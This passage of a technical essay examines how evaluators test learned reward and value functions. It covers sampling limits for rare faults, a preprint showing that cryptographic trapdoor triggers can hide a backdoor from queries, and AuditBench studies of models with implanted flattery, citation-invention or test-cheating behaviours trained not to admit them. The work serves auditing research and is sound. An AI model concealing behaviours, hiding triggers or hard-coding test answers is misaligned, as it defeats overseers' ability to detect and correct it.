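Here p and q are the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models, respectively, give to the answer. The second factor is the same kind of log ratio as in an implicit reward model. The first factor keeps answers that neither model would write from dominating the results. For example, an answer with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 scores 0.35, while one with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ has a much larger log ratio but a score of practically zero. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than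 "Love".

They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing before it closed. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset seemed enough to offset most of it, but did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

This means that the base model can determine how a reward model behaves where the preference data provide little information. Two reward models built on different base models may therefore differ in a predictable direction, even if they have the same training data and similar benchmark scores. An evaluator who knows the base model can use the expected difference to choose queries. The result concerns very short answers, and the evidence that it extends to longer ones is preliminary.

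### The arithmetic of rare faults

Most functions have far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the evaluator has to draw a sample. Suppose the function badly misvalues a share ε of the test population. The probability that m random queries miss every one of these cases is

(1 − ε)^m,

which is close to e^(−εm) when ε is small. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the evaluator needs about 3/ε queries, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

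| Share of cases misvalued | Chance that 1,000 queries miss them all | Queries for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

If 1,000 random queries turn up no fault, the evaluator can use the same formula in reverse to say with 95% confidence that the function misvalues at most 3 in 1,000 cases in that population.

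Running a function 30,000 times often takes little compute, but the evaluator also needs a reference value for every case to notice the fault when it comes up. If human judges recognise only 80% of bad valuations, the number of runs needed rises from 30,000 to about 37,000.

Selection can make a rare fault matter much more, as in the earlier best-of-N example. If a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases produces the highest scores, it will determine the result of about 10% of best-of-1,000 selections.

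### Two functions that look the same in testing

All of this assumes that the test population resembles the cases in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when the two differ. Srivastava compares two functions that give the same outputs except on a small set of trigger cases, where one is safe and the other does badly. Trigger cases make up a share ε of the test population but a larger share δ of the cases in use. The fault can arise without anyone planting it, as in one of the preprint's examples, a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow and then driven in a snowy region.

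Let each case have a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the difference between the average loss on trigger cases and on other cases. In use, the bad function's average loss exceeds the good one's by at least δL. If m random test cases include no trigger, both functions have produced identical outputs, and the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two functions is at least

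(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With δ = 0.5, L = 1, ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,000, this is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. A direct calculation gives a bound about twice the preprint's. If the good function has no loss, the average loss in use is 0 for that function and 0.5 for the other. An evaluator who has seen no trigger can minimise the worst-case error by guessing 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 for both functions. The evaluator sees no trigger about 90% of the time, so the expected error on at least one function is at least about 0.23.

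The bound applies to evaluators who draw cases at random from the test population, so it holds equally for recorded outputs. It depends as much on where the cases come from as on what the evaluator can do with the function. If the evaluator could draw ten cases from actual use, where half are triggers, the chance of drawing no triggers would be about 1 in 1,000.

### Evaluators who choose their queries

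An evaluator who can query the function can choose which cases to try instead of sampling them at random. Someone testing the car could try snow because they know cars are driven in snow. To cover such evaluators, Srivastava needs triggers that no one could guess. The proof uses a randomly chosen formula to give every case a number between 0 and 1, and makes the case a trigger if its number is below ε. The formula is a polynomial with m random coefficients, so for up to m queries, the evaluator can't predict the next case's number from the earlier ones. Each query therefore has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it, and the probability that m queries find one is at most mε.

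The bound on the expected error is now

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, it is about 0.00002, or about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, just as rare in use as in testing, so an evaluator who fails to find them and reports a loss of zero is off by only about 0.0001 on average. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that the much larger gap between ε and δ must come from something else.

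The preprint's stronger result creates this gap with a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each case has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only when f(π) = x. An evaluator who tries pairs at random will almost never find a match. Someone in the deployment environment who holds the key can start from any x and work out a matching π, so every case in deployment can trigger the misbehaviour.

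This shows that a fault can be common in use and still practically impossible to find with queries. But the proof assumes that such functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the evaluator can't calculate f. Otherwise the evaluator could choose any π, calculate x = f(π) and trigger the fault with the first query. The model has to calculate f to recognise its triggers, so an evaluator with internal access might be able to extract f from the weights. That would be an advantage over queries, provided the evaluator could recognise f among everything else the weights encode.

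Srivastava also points out that the theorems construct worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. They matter most when someone claims that no fault exists, or when a developer might have hidden one deliberately. They give little reason to distrust a measured average when the test cases come from the population the model is used on.

### Where the gain from internal access comes from

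The preprint also contains a positive result for internal access. It supposes that the evaluator has a probe, a procedure that reads the model's internals and reports whether a case is a trigger. The probe's quality is γ, the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other cases it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses has γ = 0. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, the theorem says that it is enough to have

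(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

cases from use and the same number from the test population. For a perfect probe, r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is about 9,900 of each.

This evaluator has been given something besides internal access. The evaluators in the theorems about queries had no cases from actual use, while this one has thousands. With those cases and their losses, no probe is necessary. The evaluator can average the losses, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that the preprint itself uses, gives the number required:

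ln(2/η) / (2r²)

For the same accuracy and confidence, this is about 184 cases, around one-fiftieth of the number the theorem requires even with a perfect probe. The improvement comes from sampling the right population, so the comparison doesn't show that internal access overcomes the limits of queries.

A probe could still help when the evaluator has cases from use but no losses for them, for example because reference values are hard to obtain. The probe could estimate how common triggers are in use, and the evaluator would need losses only for some cases with triggers and some without. However, the theorem takes these losses from the test population, and its proof treats every test case as informative about both kinds. If 1 in 10,000 cases in that population has a trigger, a sample of 9,900 contains about one trigger case on average and none 37% of the time. The theorem's formula doesn't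 account for this, so the number of test cases it gives isn't always enough.

The preprint's correction for an imperfect probe also fails in general. Suppose the probe is right about 90% of triggers and 90% of other cases, triggers make up 10% of the cases, and the true losses are 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. With unlimited data, the correction estimates the loss on triggers as 0.56 instead of 1. A better analysis might repair these problems in the proof. A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes a working probe. To build one, an evaluator would normally need examples of triggers, or some other way to find out what the model treats differently.

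### Assumptions that reduce the number of queries

Rare faults take fewer queries to find if the evaluator knows something about where they are. Suppose 1% of the answers in a population contain a table, and a reward model misvalues 1% of those and no others, so it misvalues 1 answer in 10,000 overall. An evaluator who suspects tables can draw 300 answers with a table and 300 without, and will find three faults on average. To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator weights each answer by its probability in the population divided by its probability in the sample. For an answer with a table the weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so three faults give an estimate of 3 × 0.02/600, or 1 in 10,000.

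Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is right on average even if the suspicion is wrong, but any single test may then give a useless estimate. If the faults were instead in a rare kind of answer without tables, the 300 answers without tables would probably include no faulty ones, and the evaluator would report a rate of zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024) automate the search for a good sampling distribution in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often small language models would produce particular tokens, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their methods were limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and they used about 4 billion random samples to get the reference probabilities. Importance sampling did better than random sampling, but they used gradients to decide which inputs to favour, so their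 version requires internal access. They also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's activations or outputs and extrapolating to values too rare to observe. This needs no example of the rare output, but it depends on assumptions about the distribution's shape. It usually did worse than importance sampling, though still better than random sampling.

Both approaches have trouble with the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches over inputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero, while the leading extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Their own method estimates a rare event's probability in stages, multiplying the probability of passing a first threshold by the probability of passing a second given the first, and so on. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give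 one in a million. The method still relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and the models they tested had at most four layers.

These experiments count events that a program can recognise. An evaluator could use similar methods to estimate how often a reward model's score exceeds 10, but not how often such a score is wrong.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test queries to a much larger deployment. It uses each query's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour to fit an extreme-value distribution, the kind statisticians use for floods and other record events. The forecast assumes that the test captures the upper tail and that future queries resemble past ones. A new kind of prompt could break the second assumption even if the model stayed the same.

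### What an evaluator can report

With query access to the full input and good reference values, an evaluator can estimate the average error over a stated population. The number of cases needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the size of the population. For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, about 184 random cases are enough for a margin of 0.1, and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. A complete failure on 1 case in 10,000 would change the average by only 0.0001, which is too little to detect at either margin.

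The evaluator can report every fault the queries found. One bad valuation refutes a claim that the function never fails badly, whether the evaluator found it by luck, by guesswork or with gradients. But the evaluator can't use a deliberate search to estimate how common the fault is without knowing how much more likely the search was than random sampling to pick faulty cases.

A search that finds no faults supports a narrower conclusion. After 30,000 random queries without a fault, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the function misvalues no more than 1 in 10,000 cases in the population sampled. A developer who then scores 10 million cases of the same kind could still get 1,000 bad valuations. To rule out faults altogether, the evaluator would have to try every input, as with the one-token answers, or have independent reason to believe that the function can't change abruptly between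 the inputs tried.

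## Examining the function from the inside

Reading the coefficients of the earlier polynomial V₂ is enough to know all its values. But a neural network can have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them which houses it overvalues. So evaluators use internal access mainly to find clues, such as which parts of an input affect the value, and then check those clues by running the function.

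The simplest clue is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with small changes to each number in the input. For an image, an evaluator can draw these rates as a saliency map, in which the pixels with the largest gradients stand out.

A gradient describes only small changes around one input. The slope of V₂ is 3(x − 2)², which is zero at x = 2. An evaluator who checked the gradient only at that point would conclude that x hardly matters, although V₂ rises from 2 to 29 between x = 2 and x = 5.

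An evaluator can also estimate a gradient without internal access, by changing each input number slightly in turn and running the function again. With 242 input numbers, as in one of the examples below, this takes 243 queries. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs, and this saving matters more for large inputs.

### The CoinRun critic

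In the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic. Both used the same image-processing network. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent usually still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere.

This behaviour doesn't show what the critic had learned, so the researchers ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be.

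The end of a level is both far to the right and next to a wall, and either feature could have been responsible. The researchers made saliency maps of the critic's output, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept moving right. But the critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training.

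| Step | Result | What the evaluator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | The agent still runs to the end | Run the agent and edit the game |
| Value 950 images | The end of the level matters, the coin doesn't | Run the critic on chosen images |
| Make saliency maps | The wall stands out at least as much as the coin | Calculate gradients |
| Make the wall permeable | The agent walks on, but the critic's value peaks before the wall | Run the agent and the critic, and edit the game |

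An evaluator who saw only the agent's behaviour would have concluded that it had learned to move right, and might have wrongly assumed that the critic gave the highest values to positions furthest to the right. Langosco and colleagues point out that the opposite mismatch is also possible, where an agent pursues the wrong goal even though its critic has learned the correct values.

Only the saliency maps required access to the critic's internals, and they were the least conclusive evidence. The researchers found the sign of the gradients hard to interpret, since a dangerous buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the value, so they used only the gradients' size. They also say the maps alone couldn't rule out some influence from the coin. The 950 images were much better evidence on that point, but that test, like the Amidar ones, requires the evaluator to query the critic as well as watch the agent.

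### A reward for a missing block

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined a reward function directly, rather than through a surrogate, and used gradients to work out the rule it had learned. They argue that a reward function may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it, because a goal can be simple even when the means of achieving it are complicated.

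Their simplest example is an agent on a small grid with a goal block in either the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 when it covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function receives two greyscale images of 11 × 11 pixels, one from before a move and one from after. The researchers trained this function to reproduce the true reward on the moves of an expert agent.

A function that calculates the reward as the game does needs the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent has covered it. But the gradients were large only for the second image. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the function had instead learned to return 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule always gives the right answer in training, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

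They tested the guess with images that they made by hand.

| Situation after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, which the agent has just covered | 1 | About 1 |
| One goal, with the agent elsewhere | 0 | About 0 |
| No goal on the grid | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, one of which the agent has just covered | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

The last three rows can't occur in the training environment, so no held-out test drawn from it would have included them. The guess was right for the rows with no goal and two goals, but it didn't predict the negative value for many goals. The function seems to lower the reward further when more goal blocks are visible.

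Making these images required only queries to the model. The gradients were useful for choosing which images to make. Someone without access to the weights could have estimated the gradients with 243 queries for each move, or might have thought of removing the goal without computing them.

The researchers also trained reward functions for two Atari video games, where a reward of 1 meant that the player had just scored. Each input was four successive screens, or 28,224 numbers. Single pixels mean little in such images, so the researchers blurred one region at a time and measured how much the output changed, which also requires only queries to the function.

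In Breakout, where the player hits a ball against rows of blocks, blurring the ball usually had the largest effect. In Seaquest, a submarine game, blurring the player's score had the largest effect. This display changes as soon as the player scores, so the function could determine the reward from it without recognising anything else in the game. The Breakout display updates one step too late for that. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the outputs for Breakout stayed the same and those for Seaquest became much noisier.

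### A wrong reward that still works

Faults like these do not always cause bad behaviour. Michaud and colleagues tested their effect by training new policies on the faulty reward functions, as in the retraining tests described earlier. Putting two goals on the grid made the learned reward wrong almost everywhere, but policies trained on it still earned nearly the same true reward as policies trained on the correct one.

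The reason is that the errors preserved the order of the outcomes. With two goals on the grid, the learned reward for reaching a goal fell from 1 to about 0, but the reward for not reaching one was slightly negative, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

The results in the Atari games are harder to interpret. The table shows the true return of policies trained on the true reward and on the learned rewards. All the learned rewards were trained with the score on screen.

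| Game | Score on screen | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | Yes | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 259 | 90 | 35% |

Removing the score disrupted the Seaquest reward function's outputs, but a policy trained on the altered function did better relative to the true reward than before. In Breakout, removing the score left the outputs unchanged, but the policy did slightly worse. These are single figures without margins of error, so the changes may be due to chance. Still, they give no sign that the feature with the largest effect on the reward mattered most for the policy.

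Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. But rescaling the outputs is harmless, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may send the agent to the wrong state even though the outputs barely change. They suggest that better methods might build on measures such as the EPIC distance, which ignores some harmless changes.

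A reward function that works well in one new environment may still be unsafe in another. The researchers imagine a grid with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would be about 1 with no goal in view, so it would encourage the agent to touch the object. The agent could then never earn any true reward. This danger shows up in the tests with hand-made images but not in the policies trained with two goals.

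### Changing a concept inside the model

Pixels and named fields are easy to edit, but some concepts have no field. A house listing may suggest a wealthy neighbourhood through its wording, the cars in the photographs and the style of the kitchen. An evaluator who changes only the postcode leaves all these signs in place. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need internal access partly because queries are limited in this way. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) developed a method for using that access.

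Their method has six steps. The auditor

1. describes how people will use the model,
2. states which concepts should or shouldn't affect its output,
3. writes test inputs with the explicit signs of the concept removed or set to neutral,
4. finds a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept,
5. moves the activations along this direction and records the outputs, and
6. compares the size of the effect with a limit.

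Activations are the numbers a network calculates on the way from input to output. To find the direction for gender, the researchers gave the model sentences about men and women, including stereotyped descriptions. They averaged the activations at one layer, giving more weight to sentences that the model associated strongly with one gender, and measured them relative to neutral sentences. They then scaled the resulting steering vector v to match the range of gender associations in a separate set of sentences.

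If h is the activation for a test input, the changed activation is

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along v̂ from the average activation on the neutral sentences. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the concept, and adding λv puts back a chosen amount. Suppose h = (3, 5), the neutral average is (1, 0) and v = (2, 0). Then ρ = 2, and removing the concept changes only the first coordinate, giving (1, 5). Adding λv then gives (3, 5) for λ = 1 and (−1, 5) for λ = −1.

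The auditor repeats this for eleven values of λ from −1 to 1 and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score. The auditor needs to read and change activations but doesn't need gradients.

In one test, language models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The researchers compared steering with a standard query-based test, in which they changed the applicant's stated gender. Later they also tried replacing the stated gender with a first name. The table gives the effects on the predicted chance of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the models predicted a lower chance of bad credit for women than for men.

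| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering | Adding names used almost only for one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

For Llama, changing the stated gender made almost no difference, but steering indicated a bias against men, and the test using names then showed the same bias in ordinary inputs. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the test using names showed a bias in the same direction as steering did, but changing the stated gender did not. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering detects real biases that the usual test misses.

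The agreement on size is less convincing. When the researchers also included names with up to 10% of their bearers from the other sex, Llama's effect fell from −4.3 to −1.3. These names are still strongly associated with one sex, so the larger figure may partly reflect the names' other associations, such as age or ethnicity. The scores in the table are also not strictly comparable, because a steering score is a slope that depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

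They checked whether steering disturbed anything besides gender. For each other input, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variance in the predictions that it explained by itself. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for changing the stated gender and 0.07 for adding names. Steering is therefore unlikely to have affected the predictions through accidental damage to the model's use of the main financial information.

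A test on criminal trials shows that steering results can be hard to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant from a single quotation, in either African American or mainstream English. Steering towards the concept of a Black speaker raised the conviction rate for all four models. But when the researchers stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Changing only the dialect, from mainstream to African American English, also lowered the conviction rate for three of the four, though by less than 2 points.

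Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often associated the dialect sentences with a different group from the one on the label. This may explain why dialect and stated race gave different results. It doesn't show that steering correctly predicts how the models would treat Black defendants. Steering might produce activations that no real text does, so an auditor needs ordinary inputs that have the same effect. The researchers found such inputs for credit scoring, but in these two tests on trials, the inputs mostly had the opposite effect.

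Different steering vectors for the same concept usually showed a bias in the same direction, but not always of the same size. For one legal model, a vector from the dialect sentences had an effect of 20 points on convictions, while one from texts about racial identity had an effect of 5. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, which isn't true of every concept.

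An auditor could apply the same test to a reward model built from a language model. If λ ranges from −1 to 1 and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of λ, the score changes by 1.0 over the full range. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 1.0 higher than an otherwise equal one is preferred 73% of the time. However, the extraction method uses a language model's word probabilities, which a reward model that returns only a score does not produce. The auditor could instead use sentences labelled as belonging to one of two groups, and take the difference between the groups' average activations.

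### A comparison with query-based tools

These examples show that internal access can help, but not whether the same effort spent on queries would have achieved more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 language models, using 14 implanted behaviours such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, using two ways of implanting it and two ways of teaching the model not to admit it.

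A language model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three tools that worked through queries raised this rate. The best tool, which reached 58.0%, used another language model to write up to 100 varied openings of texts at a time and had the model under investigation continue them. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the model write what a user might say next, and the other forced its answers to begin with certain words.

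When the agent had to write the inputs for these tools itself, its success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs with the simpler text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. The improvement came much more from automatically trying many varied inputs than from being able to submit inputs.

The five internal tools included steering vectors and methods that translate activations into words or topics. Their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In one group of models, the researchers implanted the behaviour with documents that described it, then taught concealment by having the model imitate answers that did not reveal it. Internal tools raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the researchers implanted the behaviour with sample conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. When they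 used a tougher method that also penalised admissions, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

The success of query-based tools also depended on how the models were trained. On the models trained with documents, the best query-based tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On the models trained with sample conversations and the tougher concealment method, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

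Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, one tool indicated topics such as the input format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another tool steered models towards honesty, but the models then often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence.

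The comparison therefore measures particular tools as used by a particular agent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* reports an honesty-steering tool that succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs on the models trained with documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool. The new tool did about as well as the best query-based tool on the same models, but how well it would work on the harder models is less clear.

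Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of models with known behaviours from one base model, then trained an adapter, a small addition to the weights, that causes such models to describe what they have learned. With the adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench. The best competing tool they tested scored 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own tool, so the advantage over queries may be negligible. The adapter worked less well on behaviours already present in the base model. In two tests, models described such behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later.

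### Do these results apply to value functions?

The query-based tools in AuditBench need more access than a public chat interface usually permits. The evaluator must control the hidden markers that separate the speakers to have a model write the user's next message, and must be able to leave those markers out to have it continue a raw text. The interface must also let the evaluator force the beginning of an answer. The tools therefore require queries on the full input, only some of which a chat window accepts, but they don't require weights or activations.

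None of the three tools would work on an ordinary reward model, which scores texts but doesn't write any. For the same reason, it couldn't be trained to conceal a behaviour in conversation. An evaluator could still use the idea of generating many varied inputs, for example by having another language model write 100 answers in different styles, and then look for odd patterns in the scores.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a problem more like testing a value function. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An investigating system received a model's answers in ten random cases and had to predict its answers in 90 others. Depending on the test, it also received the output of one tool for the same ten cases.

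For the models that could explain their rule correctly, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When a model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the other internal tools did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tended to show which fields affected the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which fields were present and their values.

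Value functions usually give no explanation, so the modest gain from gradients is probably the more relevant result. But the investigating system couldn't choose its queries. An evaluator who can choose them could take one case, change each of its ten fields in turn, and see which changes alter the decision. Repeating this for a few dozen cases would take several hundred queries and could reveal much of the rule without gradients.

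All of these comparisons use behaviours that researchers implanted through training, which can itself affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models on rules from Zhong and colleagues' study, using DPO instead of imitation. The original models had lost some of their general ability to converse, and retraining restored most of it. Where general abilities improved more, a tool that translates activations into words, one of those that had seemed useless, also became more helpful for recovering the rule. The evidence is a correlation, but some internal tools may have failed partly because the training had damaged the models.

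*Would this change your answer? (2026)* notes that it is also uncertain how well any of the tools would find faults that nobody implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues think such faults might be harder to find, because implanting a behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. The CoinRun critic and the Seaquest reward had faults that arose in ordinary training, but both models are much smaller than a modern reward model. No experiment described here compares internal and query-based tools on naturally occurring faults in large reward models.

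### From a clue to a decision

It makes sense for an evaluator with internal access to first use the internals to form a hypothesis, then confirm it with constructed inputs, and finally check whether the fault changes any decisions. Michaud and colleagues worked in roughly this order. They recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them, because hand-made inputs are more informative but take longer to construct.

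Suppose a model estimates the value of houses from their listings, and its gradients are large in the corner of the photographs where one estate agency prints its logo. The evaluator hypothesises that the logo raises the model's estimate, perhaps because the agency sold mostly expensive houses in the training data. To test this, the evaluator runs the model on 200 listings, each with and without the logo.

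This test has an important practical advantage, which is that the evaluator doesn't need to know what the houses are worth. If x is the original listing, x′ is the same listing with the logo added, and the logo doesn't affect the sale price, then R(x′) = R(x) and

V(x′) − V(x) = [V(x′) − R(x′)] − [V(x) − R(x)].

The left-hand side is the change in the function's value, and the right-hand side is the change in its error. If the logo raises the value by 30,000, at least one of the two valuations is wrong by 15,000 or more. The test can't identify which one, so measuring accuracy still requires sale prices.

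Any strange patch in a photograph could change the value, so the evaluator should also paste in a plain patch of the same size. If the logo raises values by 8% and the plain patch hardly changes them, the logo itself is probably responsible. The evaluator can also remove the logo from listings that already have it, and try several logos at once, as Michaud and colleagues did with goal blocks. A hypothesis that correctly predicts all of these results is more likely to describe the function's actual rule.

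Whether the 8% matters depends on the decision. If a buyer purchases only when the model's value is at least 10% above the asking price, the logo changes the choice only for houses whose value without it is between about 2% and 10% above the asking price. If 12% of the agency's listings fall in that range, the logo changes the buyer's decision on those 12%. If a tax assessor used the same model, the logo would affect the bill of every house that has it.

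If developers use the function to train a policy, this check requires a retraining test. The evaluator should report a confirmed fault even if it changes no decisions yet, and state the conditions under which it could. In the grid example, the developer would need to know that the reward becomes dangerous if anything can remove the goal blocks.

A developer with access to the weights could produce the saliency maps, and an outside evaluator could test the resulting hypotheses through queries alone. Without the developer's help, the outside evaluator can find hypotheses by scoring many varied inputs. Results from AuditBench suggest that this is often at least as productive.

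Constructed inputs may also fail to confirm a hypothesis, as in the test on criminal trials. The evaluator should then report only that the output is sensitive to a change in the activations, not that the function treats real cases wrongly. Repeated failure to find an input that triggers the fault is usually a reason to doubt the hypothesis. It is weaker evidence if someone may have hidden the fault deliberately, since Srivastava's construction shows that a trigger can be practically impossible to find by trial and error.
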